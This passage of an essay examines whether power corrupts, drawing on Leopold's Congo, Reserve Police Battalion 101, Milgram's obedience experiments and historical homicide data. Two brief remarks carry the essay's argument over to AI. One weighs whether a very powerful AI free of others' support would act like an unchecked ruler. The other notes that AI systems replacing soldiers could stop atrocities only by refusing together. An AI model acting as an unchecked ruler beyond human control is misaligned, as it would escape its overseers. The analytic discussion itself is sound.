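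Individual studies still differ in their findings. Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2017), in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers*, told some participants that they would lead a group project and decide how much its members earned. This had no significant effect on how much they cooperated across a range of economic games. Other participants, who expected to spend ten minutes with puppies, cooperated more than the control group. In *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more likely than those in high-status roles to prevent harm or give help at the expense of their own reputation. People of higher social class also seem to be slightly more generous and cooperative, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2025) in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*.

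The evidence that accountability restrains people is therefore stronger than the evidence that power corrupts the mind. Brazilian mayors stole more when they no longer needed votes, and students took more when they had more to gain. But experiments that only made people feel powerful did not, on average, make them more selfish.

### Who seeks power

The experiments assign power at random, so attraction to power can't explain their results. Real rulers are rarely chosen at random, and Bendahan and colleagues point out that corruption among officeholders could therefore reflect the kind of people who want office.

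Two studies of students suggest that whether dishonest people seek government jobs depends on the country. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang found that Indian students who cheated more in a dice game were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where students who were more honest were more likely to prefer public service. A plausible reason is that government jobs offer dishonest people more opportunities where corruption is common. If so, institutions affect who seeks power as well as how they use it. But wanting an ordinary government job is very different from wanting to rule a country.

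Leopold inherited the Belgian throne, but he acquired the Congo only after several failed attempts to get a colony elsewhere. A king who wanted a colony less would never have acquired one, so there would be no record of how he ran it.

Staying in power is another form of selection. Bueno de Mesquita notes that autocrats face a high risk of removal in their first year or two, while they are still proving that they can reward their backers. Those who would rather spend money on the public may not last. Long-serving autocrats may therefore be worse than a random person would be in their place. Historians also know far more about them than about rulers who lost power within months.

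### Rulers who restrained themselves

Some people have had great power and given it up. George Washington resigned as commander of a victorious army in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797 after two terms, although no law required him to. Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, handed most of his executive powers to a cabinet in 1998 and gave parliament the right to remove the monarch. Many Bhutanese asked him to keep the old system, but he abdicated in 2006, shortly before the country's first parliamentary elections.

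Bueno de Mesquita accepts that civic-minded autocrats exist, and names Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China. His theory allows for them because an autocrat who has paid off a few backers can spend the rest of the budget however he likes, including on schools. Who the leader is matters much more when voters can't remove him, because the threat of removal forces good and bad leaders to behave alike. He adds that good intentions are not enough, since Mao Zedong seems to have wanted to help the poor but caused them immense suffering.

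These cases show that power does not corrupt everyone. We cannot infer from them how many people would resist it, because historians remember such rulers for being exceptional. Their motives are also uncertain. Washington cared intensely about his reputation among the fellow citizens he went home to live with. Other rulers share power because they have to. Bueno de Mesquita cites work with Alastair Smith which concludes that leaders broaden their coalitions only when they lack the money to fight off or buy off a threat. Bhutan does not fit that conclusion well, because its king seems to have wanted reform more than most of his subjects did.

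A ruler can also be restrained towards some people and harsh towards others. Washington gave up power over his fellow citizens, but he enslaved more than a hundred people and freed them only in his will. During Wangchuck's reign, around 1990, the Bhutanese government drove out a large part of the country's Nepali-speaking minority, and about 100,000 people ended up in refugee camps. Both cases support the explanation that Bueno de Mesquita plays down in Leopold's case. Whether a ruler thinks people deserve concern matters most when they cannot hold him to account.

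### The limits of human power

Leopold was about as free from his subjects as any modern ruler has been, but he still depended heavily on other people. He needed soldiers to enforce the quotas, officers to command them and foreign customers to buy the rubber. Soldiers could refuse orders, although research on obedience suggests few people do. In Bueno de Mesquita's terms, a ruler's winning coalition can be tiny, but every ruler needs one. He argues that both Leopold and Mobutu lost control when their backers learned that they were terminally ill and would soon be unable to pay.

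The other evidence covers a much narrower range. Brazil's second-term mayors were freed only from having to win reelection. The Swiss students controlled other people's earnings for part of a morning, under university supervision. The amounts were what a student might spend on a few meals.

Those who argue that a very powerful AI would resemble an unchecked ruler are therefore extrapolating from rulers who still needed other people's support. A ruler who needed nobody might behave worse than they did, because he would have no outside reason to behave well, or better, because he would have no backers to pay off and no rivals to fear. Those pressures account for much of what Leopold and Mobutu did.

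## Reserve Police Battalion 101 and the obedience experiments

Leopold could exploit the Congo only because soldiers obeyed his officers. We can rarely tell whether such soldiers would rather have refused, because armies punish refusal. But in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland ordered a massacre and told his men they could opt out.

The historian Christopher Browning used judicial records, including the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion, to piece together what followed. His *One Day in Jozefow* (1991) describes the first massacre and how the men behaved afterwards.

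### The offer at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had almost 500 men, most of them from Hamburg. Their average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. Over 60 per cent came from the working class, most commonly dockers and truck drivers. A quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all the men had grown up before it came to power. Hardly any had been in combat, and nobody had picked them for their willingness to kill.

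At dawn on 13 July they gathered around their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, in the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Trapp, who was in tears, told them to send the young Jewish men to a labour camp and shoot the women, children and old people, about 1,500 in all. He then said that any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step out. One man stepped forward, and his captain berated him until Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Another ten or twelve men followed.

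The men had only just learned what they were there to do, and the LitCharts study guide to *Ordinary Men* quotes Browning's remark that they had very little time to think. The dozen who dropped out first are therefore a poor measure of how many were unwilling. More men dropped out during the day. Some asked their captain for other work and he refused, while others asked their sergeant and got guard duty. A few hid among the trucks or missed on purpose. One man fired past his fourth victim, ran into the forest and vomited. But when a sergeant in another company repeated the offer to be excused, none of his men accepted.

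Most of those who started shooting continued until dusk. In *Ordinary Men*, a chapter from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) estimates that at least 10 per cent but certainly no more than 20 per cent of the men did not become killers. The estimate is rough because it relies on what suspects told investigators some twenty years later.

### How killing became routine

Almost all the men were horrified at first by the massacre at Józefów. They drank heavily that night and hardly spoke, and the massacre became a taboo subject. The later killings came more easily to those who had shot all day at Józefów. The battalion also shared the work with other units. Auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps usually drove people out of their homes and onto trains to the Treblinka death camp, while the policemen guarded the perimeter. Decades later, many of the policemen insisted they had only stood guard.

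The men also searched the forests for Jews in hiding and shot those they found. By then the battalion had a core of increasingly enthusiastic killers who volunteered for these patrols. A larger group shot when assigned to but did not look for opportunities to kill, and fewer than one man in five refused or avoided shooting.

Browning concludes that the killing itself, rather than earlier combat, made the men brutal. Selection probably added to the change. For small shootings, officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing, so the most willing did more and more of the killing. The records cannot show how far each man changed.

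### Conformity or hatred

Fear of punishment does not explain why so few refused. In hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. In this battalion, Trapp openly protected those who refused.

Browning gives most weight to conformity. The battalion had to carry out the massacre whether or not a particular man took part, so anyone who refused left his share of a horrible task to his comrades. He also risked their contempt, in a hostile country where he had no one else to turn to. Most refusers said they were too weak to shoot. This implied no criticism of the men who shot, and even confirmed their belief that killing was a sign of toughness. Browning also thinks that deference to authority, ambition, war and years of racist propaganda were important.

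The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen thinks the killers' beliefs about Jews are enough to explain the killings. He and Browning set out their positions at a 1996 symposium in Washington, published as *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). According to Goldhagen, most Germans had long believed that Jews were a deadly threat, and the killers thought that exterminating them was right. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind. The policemen displayed photographs of their operations on a wall and ordered copies.

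Goldhagen's most striking example is a forced march of women prisoners from a camp at Helmbrechts in the last weeks of the war. On the second day, an adjutant to SS leader Heinrich Himmler ordered the guards to stop killing Jews. During the three-week march, the guards killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women. Obedience cannot explain this, and conformity can explain it only if the guards cared more about each other's opinions than about orders.

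Browning replied with cases in which antisemitism of the German kind seems less important:

- Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew who passed as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He recalled that 3 of the 13 policemen never took part in killing Jews and that nobody bothered them about it. The deputy commander was a sadist, but Rufeisen thought that the men generally found these killings "dirty", unlike fighting partisans.
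- Fourteen young men from Luxembourg served in Battalion 101. A German witness said that after Józefów they took part in every action.
- In January 1943 men from the battalion were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the nearby village of Niezdów and killed 12 to 15 elderly Poles, mostly women. During the shooting they learned that the policeman was only wounded, but they finished, burned the village and went to see the film.

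Rufeisen's testimony is the strongest of these, because he saw the men daily and had no reason to excuse them. The evidence on the Luxembourgers is thin. It consists of one witness's testimony and the fact that two Luxembourgers later wrote about their service without mentioning Jews. The killings at Niezdów show that the policemen could murder people other than Jews, but a single reprisal is very different from a campaign to exterminate a people.

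Goldhagen therefore seems wrong that hatred alone explains the actions of nearly all the killers, but the evidence does not show that hatred was unimportant. The investigators hardly asked about antisemitism, and a suspect who admitted to racial hatred would have been easier to convict of murder. The two explanations are also compatible, because men who had learned to think of Jews as outside their moral community had less reason to resist their comrades.

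Neither explanation depends on inborn cruelty. Goldhagen argues that Germans learned antisemitism from their parents, churches and newspapers, and that it led to genocide only when the state put it into action. He adds that re-education and the arrival of new generations largely removed it after the war. Like the diplomats in New York, the killers he describes had internalised a norm that their society taught them.

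The men's later lives also suggest that the setting mattered. Many continued as policemen in post-war Germany. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, prosecutors in Hamburg did not investigate the battalion as a whole until 1962. Fourteen men stood trial in 1967, and only five received prison terms, which appeal courts reduced. Nobody systematically tracked how the others behaved, but they do not seem to have needed a murderous temperament to do what they did in Poland.

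### Cooperation among killers

The policemen killed efficiently because they cooperated. They sealed off the village, searched houses, loaded trucks and took turns shooting in the forest. Many of them did work they hated so that others in their group would not have to do more of it, even as they murdered people outside the group.

The massacre had the structure of a public goods game. To his comrades, a man who did not shoot was a free rider, since the shooting would go ahead anyway and they would have to do his share. They punished such men much as the students in Zurich punished low contributors. They swore at a man who was loitering by the trucks. Officers gave another refuser extra guard duty and other unpleasant jobs, and did not promote him. He said they saw him as "no man". The same kinds of sanction that sustain food sharing in a camp or the upkeep of a village forest can sustain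 a massacre, because people use them to enforce whatever the group expects.

Being watched usually makes people more generous in experiments, but it made some of the policemen less merciful. They said that on patrol they let people go if no zealous comrade was there to report them. These statements are self-serving, but Browning found many accounts of men who secretly disobeyed orders to shoot infants or people in hiding. The planned, coordinated aggression that Wrangham calls proactive does not require every participant to be eager.

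### Milgram's experiments

Historians cannot rerun Józefów with a different commander, but the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran comparable experiments with less terrible orders. In 1961 and 1962, he told volunteers at Yale University that they were taking part in a study of memory. Each volunteer read word pairs to a "learner" and, after each mistake, pressed a switch to give him an electric shock. The shocks rose in steps from 15 volts to 450.

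The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version he sat in the next room, where he protested, screamed and eventually fell silent. If the volunteer hesitated, an experimenter in a laboratory coat told him to continue. Of 40 volunteers, 25 went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the plan had predicted that about one in a thousand would.

Milgram also ran many other versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 per cent went to the end. These are ten of the versions:

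| Arrangement | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the volunteer read the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Two fellow "teachers" urged the volunteer to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| Best-known version | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Volunteer had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Experimenter left and could be reached by phone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
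| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused to continue | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Volunteer chose the strength of the shocks | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The last row shows that hardly any of these people wanted to hurt the learner. Women obeyed at about the same rate as men, and moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in an industrial town made no clear difference. Milgram ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random, but chance differences between the groups could hardly explain a range from 2.5 to 92.5 per cent.

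As in the invented town, the setting's share of the variance depends on which settings the researcher includes. If going to the end counts as 1 and stopping earlier as 0, differences between the 21 versions account for about 23 per cent of the variance. If Milgram had run only the first and last versions in the table, the share would have been 81 per cent. If he had run only the best-known version, the share would have been zero, and all the variation would have seemed to come from the volunteers.

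Several of these patterns resemble what happened in Poland. Milgram's volunteers were less likely to obey when they were close to the victim and more likely to when the work was divided, and some secretly gave weaker shocks when the experimenter was away. But they had been told that the shocks would do no lasting damage, while the policemen knew they were killing people. Trapp was also a weak authority who wept over his orders, which is one reason Browning thinks conformity mattered more than obedience at Józefów.

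The version in which two fellow teachers refused may help explain why Trapp's offer had so little effect. Ninety per cent of volunteers stopped after seeing both of their peers refuse, whereas each man at Józefów saw about a dozen step forward and hundreds stay where they were.

### Later versions of the experiment

Ethics committees today would not allow anyone to repeat the full procedure. In a partial replication published in 2009, the psychologist Jerry Burger stopped everyone at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Most of Milgram's volunteers who went past that point continued to the end. In Burger's main version, 70 per cent were ready to go on, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's similar version. Among volunteers who first saw another person refuse, 63 per cent were still ready to go on. The effect of a rebellious peer may therefore be less reliable than Milgram's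 figure suggests, although Burger used one rebel instead of Milgram's two.

Other researchers have found even more obedience up to the same point. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, 90 per cent of one group and 77.5 per cent of another reached 150 volts. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. Half of them expected to change places with the learner afterwards, but this made no difference. The possibility of retaliation restrains people in many settings, but here it apparently influenced them less than the experimenter's instructions did.

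These experiments make it unlikely that Milgram's results reflected only the deference of Americans in the early 1960s, but they cannot show how many people today would continue after the learner had screamed and then gone silent.

### What the archives reveal

Researchers have tested Milgram's account against his notes, questionnaires and tape recordings, which Yale kept. Jarrett (2010), in *Milgram’s personal archive reveals how he created the ‘strongest obedience situation’*, describes Nestar Russell's study of how Milgram designed the procedure. Milgram had looked for an arrangement that most people would find hard to resist, so the 62.5 per cent obedience rate is not an estimate of how people respond to orders in general.

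Some volunteers doubted that the shocks were real. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), the psychologist Gina Perry reports that people who believed the learner was in pain were about two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. If so, some volunteers obeyed because they didn't believe they were hurting anyone. But volunteers who had gone to 450 volts had a strong motive to say later that they had suspected a trick, so the figure probably exaggerates the effect of belief.

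The psychologist David Kaposi studied recordings of 140 sessions. According to The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, the experimenter relied heavily on those two words, which nearly always worked. When the experimenter argued with volunteers, they tended to quit at once. He rarely threatened or tried to inspire them.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports a newer analysis by Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 sessions. For each shock, the volunteer was supposed to complete a sequence of five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient volunteers did this every time. They broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming. Volunteers who eventually quit broke the rules in 30.6 per cent of theirs.

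Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the supposed scientific study had collapsed, so faith in science can hardly have kept the volunteers going. The difference between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because people broke more rules as the learner's protests grew, and those who quit early missed the later stages. The obedient volunteers may also have talked over the screams because they could not bear to listen.

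### Followers or subordinates

Milgram thought that people who obey enter a state in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and no longer feel responsible. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher instead propose *engaged followership*, the view that volunteers continued when they identified with the experimenter and his scientific goals, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues drew on the Yale archive to support this view in *'Happy to have been of service'*.

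Engaged followership explains some of the differences between versions. Volunteers find it harder to side with the experimenter when the learner is a friend or when a second experimenter wants to stop. Haslam and Reicher had psychologists and students judge how strongly each version would make volunteers identify with the experimenter, and obedience was higher in the versions that scored higher. However, these scores are other people's judgments of how volunteers would have felt, rather than reports from the volunteers themselves.

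In a more direct test, however, people who identified more with the experimenter refused orders about as often as those who identified less. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar had 70 people in Ghent take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks. The experimenter ordered a shock in 64 of 96 rounds, and participants could refuse by pressing a different button. Refusal was linked to how responsible people felt and to their attitudes towards authority.

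The participants in Ghent had agreed to the shocks and knew they were bearable, so no single decision mattered much. They also had no grand scientific cause to believe in. Still, the result makes it unlikely that identification with a leader is the main reason people obey, and the Yale tapes contain few signs that the experimenter tried to win followers.

### Two mock prisons

For decades, writers on cruelty also cited the Stanford prison experiment of 1971. Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and reported that the roles alone made the guards abusive within days. Browning relied on the experiment in 1992, noting that Zimbardo's guards fell into three groups much like the policemen's.

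That comparison is no longer convincing. Thibault Le Texier's 2019 study of the Stanford archives found that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of prison they wanted and suggested ways to treat the prisoners harshly. The guards thought they were helping to run the experiment rather than taking part as subjects. Their behaviour may be another example of people following an experimenter, but it is not evidence that wearing a uniform makes people cruel.

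Reicher and Haslam ran their own mock prison with the BBC, which broadcast it in 2002. The five guards were uncomfortable with their power and failed to act together, while the ten prisoners became more united and overthrew them. Prisoners and guards then set up a commune of equals, which soon struggled because some members would not follow its rules and the others could not effectively enforce them. A few participants planned a harsher regime with themselves in charge, and the researchers ended the study early.

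The study involved only 15 men, who knew they were on television. Still, it shows that giving people power does not reliably make them tyrants, and that a group needs to cooperate to dominate others as well as to resist domination.

### Who refused

At Józefów, men in the same unit heard the same speech and acted differently, which suggests that the men themselves differed. But their situations also differed. Trapp addressed his offer to the older men, and whether those who asked later were excused depended on which superior they approached.

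One refuser, a self-employed craftsman, said that he had his own business to return to and did not care about promotion in the police. A reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Buchmann owned a lumber company and gave a similar reason. He also mentioned that he had known many Jews through his work. Buchmann had refused the day before the massacre, when the officers first learned of the plan.

Having a livelihood elsewhere is partly a matter of circumstance rather than character. It may have made refusal easier, much as a forager can more easily defy a bully if he can leave the camp. But most of the men were conscripts with civilian occupations, and most of them took part in the shootings. Buchmann may also have stressed his business to avoid making his former colleagues look morally worse.

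Knowing Jews personally could also have mattered, since few of Milgram's volunteers would shock a friend. One policeman asked to stop when he learned that his second victim was a German mother from Kassel, there with her daughter. But several others recognised Jews from Hamburg or Bremen, and Browning does not report that they all stopped.

Refusing had milder consequences than the men might have feared. Trapp let Buchmann's deputy take Buchmann's place in operations against Jews, and Buchmann eventually returned to Hamburg and was promoted. But once, when Trapp was away and the local Security Police gave the orders, Buchmann led his men to a shooting. His opposition to the killings was a lasting disposition, but whether he acted on it still depended on having someone to protect him.

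The refusers kept themselves out of the firing squads but did not prevent the massacre, because their comrades took their places. Soldiers, or AI systems that replace them, can stop an atrocity by refusing orders only if enough of them refuse together. Few people in the battalion could have safely organised a joint refusal. Men could decline to shoot, but Browning points out that the authorities court-martialled members of killing units who encouraged others to do the same.

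## The long fall in homicide, and what happens when police disappear

The killers in Battalion 101 were policemen acting for a state. Yet many historians credit states and their police with much of the decline in private killing in Europe. European homicide records go back about 800 years, so historians can track violence through many institutional changes.

### Counting medieval killings

In 1278 royal justices held a court in London and reviewed every homicide since their last visit, 25 years earlier. Their clerks recorded 145. Killings typically began as quarrels, two of them after a game of chess. The total works out to about six killings a year, or about 15 per 100,000 people if London had 40,000 inhabitants.

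The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, collected about 390 local estimates like this one from more than 90 publications. Most are based on the number of people on trial in court records, some on the number of bodies in coroners' inquests, and others on lists of suspects whom a city had banished. For recent times Eisner used national statistics, which began around 1750 in Sweden and after 1850 in most other countries.

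The average of these estimates is 41 per 100,000 in the fifteenth century, 19 in the sixteenth, 11 in the seventeenth, 3.2 in the eighteenth and 1.4 in the twentieth. The fall came at different times in different regions:

| Homicides per 100,000 people per year | England | Scandinavia | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1599 | 7 | 21 | 47 |
| 1600–1649 | 6 | 24 | 32* |
| 1700–1749 | 2 | 3 | 12* |
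| 1750–1799 | 1 | 0.7 | 9 |
| 1850–1874 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 1900–1924 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 1950–1974 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1975–1994 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

*Fewer than five estimates.

Homicide rates rose across most of Western Europe from the 1950s to the early 1990s and have since fallen. In *Modernity Strikes Back?*, Eisner attributes both the rise and the long fall before it mainly to changes in how often men fought each other in public.

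### How far to trust the figures

Medieval Oxford shows how uncertain a single estimate can be. An early study put its homicide rate at 110 per 100,000. The University of Cambridge's *Medieval Murder Maps* gives 60 to 75, and Newser's *Murder Maps Trace Bloodshed Across Medieval England* reports a 2025 figure of about 100 from the same researchers. Oxford had about 7,000 inhabitants, so one more killing a year raises the rate by about 14 per 100,000.

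Historical homicide rates have two known errors, which work in opposite directions. Many medieval killings never reached court. In Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial, so rates based on trials understate how violent the past was. Homicide rates also overstate past violence relative to today's, because many victims died of wounds that doctors could now treat. In New York in the middle of the nineteenth century, only about half of homicide victims died within 24 hours, and modern medicine could have saved most of the others. Killing may therefore have fallen about twice as far as violence did, which is a large error but still small compared with a thirtyfold fall in homicide.

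In *Hard numbers?*, Schwerhoff, Seebröker and colleagues (2021) make the more damaging criticism that researchers have tended to believe high homicide figures for the Middle Ages and dismiss low ones as incomplete. The historian who calculated the figure of 110 for Oxford had six years of records and dropped the two with the fewest killings. Eisner used a rate of 20 for Nuremberg, but Schwerhoff and colleagues get about 7.5 when they include years in which the city recorded other crimes but no killings.

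Population figures are just as uncertain. One study put the homicide rate in early seventeenth-century Hertfordshire at 17.4, but a later, much larger estimate of the county's population lowers the rate to 3.6. The database also has no usable English figures for the period from about 1350 to 1559, during which the fall may have begun.

Schwerhoff and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet proved a long-term decline since the Middle Ages. They have good reason to distrust the figure of 41 for the fifteenth century, but their best German evidence also points to a fall. For Cologne, where officials kept a register of violent deaths, they calculate rates of roughly 7 to 13 per 100,000 between 1468 and 1718, compared with Eisner's average of 1.2 for Germany and Switzerland in the late twentieth century. The fall may have been closer to tenfold than thirtyfold, and in Cologne it apparently came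 after 1700. These objections hardly affect the Italian fall since the 1870s, which rests on national statistics.

### Why genes cannot be the main cause

Italy's homicide rate fell from 5.5 in the last quarter of the nineteenth century to 1.3 in the third quarter of the twentieth, over about three generations. Evolution rarely changes a complex trait that quickly. The later rise took less than two generations and happened in many countries at once.

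A calculation with generous assumptions suggests that states could not have done much to breed violence out of the population by executing violent men. The assumptions are that a tendency to violence follows a bell curve, that genes account for half of its variance, that the most violent 1 per cent of men become killers, and that courts execute every one of them before he has children.

Removing the top 1 per cent lowers the average among the remaining men by only 0.027 standard deviations. Women face no such selection, which halves the effect on the next generation, and the heritability of one half halves it again:

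change per generation = ½ × ½ × 0.027 ≈ 0.007 standard deviations

After 400 years, or 16 generations, the share of men who kill would have fallen from 1 per cent to just under 0.8 per cent, whereas a tenfold fall would have taken it to 0.1 per cent. Genetic change may have contributed a little, but it cannot explain most of a fall this fast. It could have had a much larger effect over the 300,000 years of Wrangham's theory.

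### Force, self-control, trade and impunity

In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher to death for calling his family villains. The judges ruled it an "honorable manslaughter". Oechen paid the victim's family a fine and lived a respectable life afterward. During the sixteenth century, European rulers increasingly punished such killers as criminals instead of letting the families settle the cases.

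The sociologist Norbert Elias built a theory on this growth of state power. In the 1930s he argued that kings gradually took control of violence and turned warrior nobles into courtiers, who advanced through good manners and foresight instead of fighting. Other classes copied them. Trade had a similar effect, because people who depend on many others have more to lose from an outburst. Over generations, Elias thought, people internalized these outside controls as self-control. On this account, much of the effect of institutions came from changing people's dispositions.

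Nobles became less violent, as the theory predicts. Medieval killers came from every class, and violence became concentrated among the poor only as the overall rate fell. The state's role in the decline is less clear. Some Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants and remained violent, while homicide fell early in England, which had few armed forces, and in the Low Countries, which had no strong central government. Eisner thinks the decline matches the growth of trust in the state better than the growth of its power to coerce.

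*US Homicide in Historical Perspective*, by the historian Randolph Roth (2024), also stresses whether people consider their government legitimate and feel they belong with their fellow citizens. In earlier work on colonial New England, Roth found that a sudden drop in killings among the colonists coincided with wars that united them against Native Americans and the French, not with stronger courts or better policing. The colonists may have become more peaceful with each other partly because they shared enemies.

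Commerce alone cannot be enough to reduce violence, since medieval Venice and Florence were great trading cities and also very violent. The kind of trade may matter, as it did for the Ethiopian cattle sellers who had to deal honestly with strangers. In nineteenth-century Italy, homicide was lower in the more industrial north, at 3.6 per 100,000 in the district of Milan compared with 45.1 in Palermo's. But the north also had more schools and better relations between citizens and officials.

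Killers may also have become more likely to be caught. Medieval English towns had no professional police. According to the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025), the law obliged passers-by to raise a "hue and cry" after a killing. Newser reports that only 23 per cent of homicides in the project's records led to an arrest.

Some countries still punish few killers. In the lecture *Tendencias historicas y diferencias transnacionales en los homicidios*, Eisner roughly estimated that Honduras averaged one year in prison per murder. The country had 80 murders per 100,000 people each year and 160 prisoners per 100,000 people, half of whom he assumed were there for murder. But impunity may be a result of violence as well as a cause, because a wave of killings can overwhelm the courts.

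Historians cannot easily separate these explanations, because literacy, trade, courts and manners all changed during the same centuries. Eisner found that book production accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in homicide rates between 1450 and 1800 (both on logarithmic scales). Reading may teach self-control, but almost anything that grew steadily over that period would show a similar correlation.

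### Pinker's wider claim

In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker used Eisner's figures as part of a broader claim that nearly every kind of violence, including war, torture and cruel punishment, has declined over thousands of years. He credited much of the decline to states, trade and wider sympathy, which he argued brought out peaceful motives that people already had.

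For prehistory, Pinker relied on skeletons with signs of violent death, and estimated that about 15 per cent of people in societies without states died in war. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that the list of burial sites included too many unusually violent places and left out many where archaeologists had found little or no violence. Bones are also ambiguous evidence, since many fatal wounds leave no mark on them and some marks come from accidents.

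Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study rare and extreme events, raised a statistical objection about modern war. They argued that very large wars are so infrequent that a few peaceful decades provide little evidence about the risk. Suppose such a war breaks out at random once a century on average. The chance of 80 years without one is then *e*^(−0.8), or about 45 per cent, even if the world has become no safer.

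These objections do not affect the homicide figures, which concern private killings within states. But a state that suppresses private violence can also organise killing on an enormous scale. Germany had little ordinary homicide in the 1930s, and its government went on to kill millions of people.

### When the police stop work

A police strike removes enforcement almost overnight, while the people, their laws and their upbringing stay the same. Montreal's police and firefighters walked out on 7 October 1969. Time's *City Without Cops* reports that the first bank was robbed by 11:20 that morning and that looting and arson followed in the evening. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Murray Hill Riot (Montreal's Night of Terror)*, about 30 people were injured in roughly 16 hours and a police officer was killed. Pinker, who was a teenager in the city, later wrote that the day ended his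 belief in anarchism.

Montreal was already in turmoil, however, with terrorist bombings and frequent bank robberies. The police strike gave taxi drivers an opportunity to act on a dispute that had begun the year before. They led a crowd to the garage of a limousine company that had exclusive rights to serve the airport, and set buses on fire. One day in one city also cannot show how much violence to expect elsewhere.

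Brazil provides better evidence because its police often strike, although the constitution forbids it. *When the State steps down* (Mancha, 2022) covers daily deaths across the country over two decades, including during 29 strikes by the Military Police, who patrol the streets. Homicides in the affected states were 45 per cent higher during the strikes. Homicides had not been rising beforehand, and deaths in car accidents did not increase, so the strikes probably caused the extra killings.

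During 194 strikes by the Civil Police, who investigate crimes, the average number of killings was no different from usual. Potential killers may be deterred more by the risk that an officer will appear at once than by the risk that a detective will find them later. But the strikes might have ended before slower investigations could affect behaviour.

A police strike in the state of Ceará in 2020 had a much larger effect. Aziani (2022), in *What happens when the police go on strike?*, estimates that it cut police presence by about half for 12 days, even after the army sent soldiers. Homicides were between 110 and 250 per cent higher than he forecast they would have been without the strike. The figure for police presence is uncertain because it relies on the police associations' own claim that 65 per cent of officers took part.

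In the districts of Fortaleza, Ceará's capital, where two gangs were competing for control, Mancha attributes about 70 per cent of the increase in homicides to the deaths of suspected gang members. He argues that each gang expected the other to attack while the police were away, so both preferred to strike first. Most of the extra victims therefore do not seem to have been ordinary citizens who died in quarrels with their neighbours.

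Where there are no such gangs, the effects can be smaller. Aziani cites a study of police strikes in 11 American cities in the 1960s and 1970s that found no effect on theft and similar crimes. Smaller cuts in policing have had mixed results. When Newark, New Jersey, laid off 13 per cent of its officers in 2010, crime rose compared with neighbouring Jersey City. But a study of 53 large American cities found no evidence that falling arrest rates raised homicide between 2010 and 2015.

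All these strikes were short, and people knew the police would return. Gangs may have hurried to settle scores while they could, which would make the effect larger than if the police had left for good. Or people may have kept to habits that would have faded over years without police, as some diplomats' parking habits seem to have.

### Why disasters are different

Earthquakes and floods can also leave a city with few working police, but they rarely lead to a crime wave. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*, reviewed research since the Second World War and concluded that looting and violent crime are rare in the emergency period, at least in developed Western countries. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that panic was of very little practical importance in the more than 500 events that the University of Delaware's Disaster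 Research Center studied. Neighbours and passers-by usually do much of the rescue work before professionals can reach the scene.

Disasters differ from police strikes in more ways than the number of officers on duty. An earthquake gives everyone the same urgent problem, and it is obvious what needs doing. Unlike the Montreal taxi dispute, it does not set one group against another. People in a disaster still have their families, jobs and reputations, and most expect to go on living with the same neighbours. Their good behaviour is evidence that order does not depend on police alone, but it is weaker evidence that people would behave well without any of these social supports.

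One exception came in 1989, when residents of the Caribbean island of St Croix looted shops on a large scale after Hurricane Hugo. The island was poor and sharply unequal, and its police were ineffective even before the storm. Quarantelli's later review, *Conventional Beliefs and Counterintuitive Realities*, still finds that looting is very rare in typical Western disasters, but says it is unclear how common it is elsewhere.

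### The few who commit most violence

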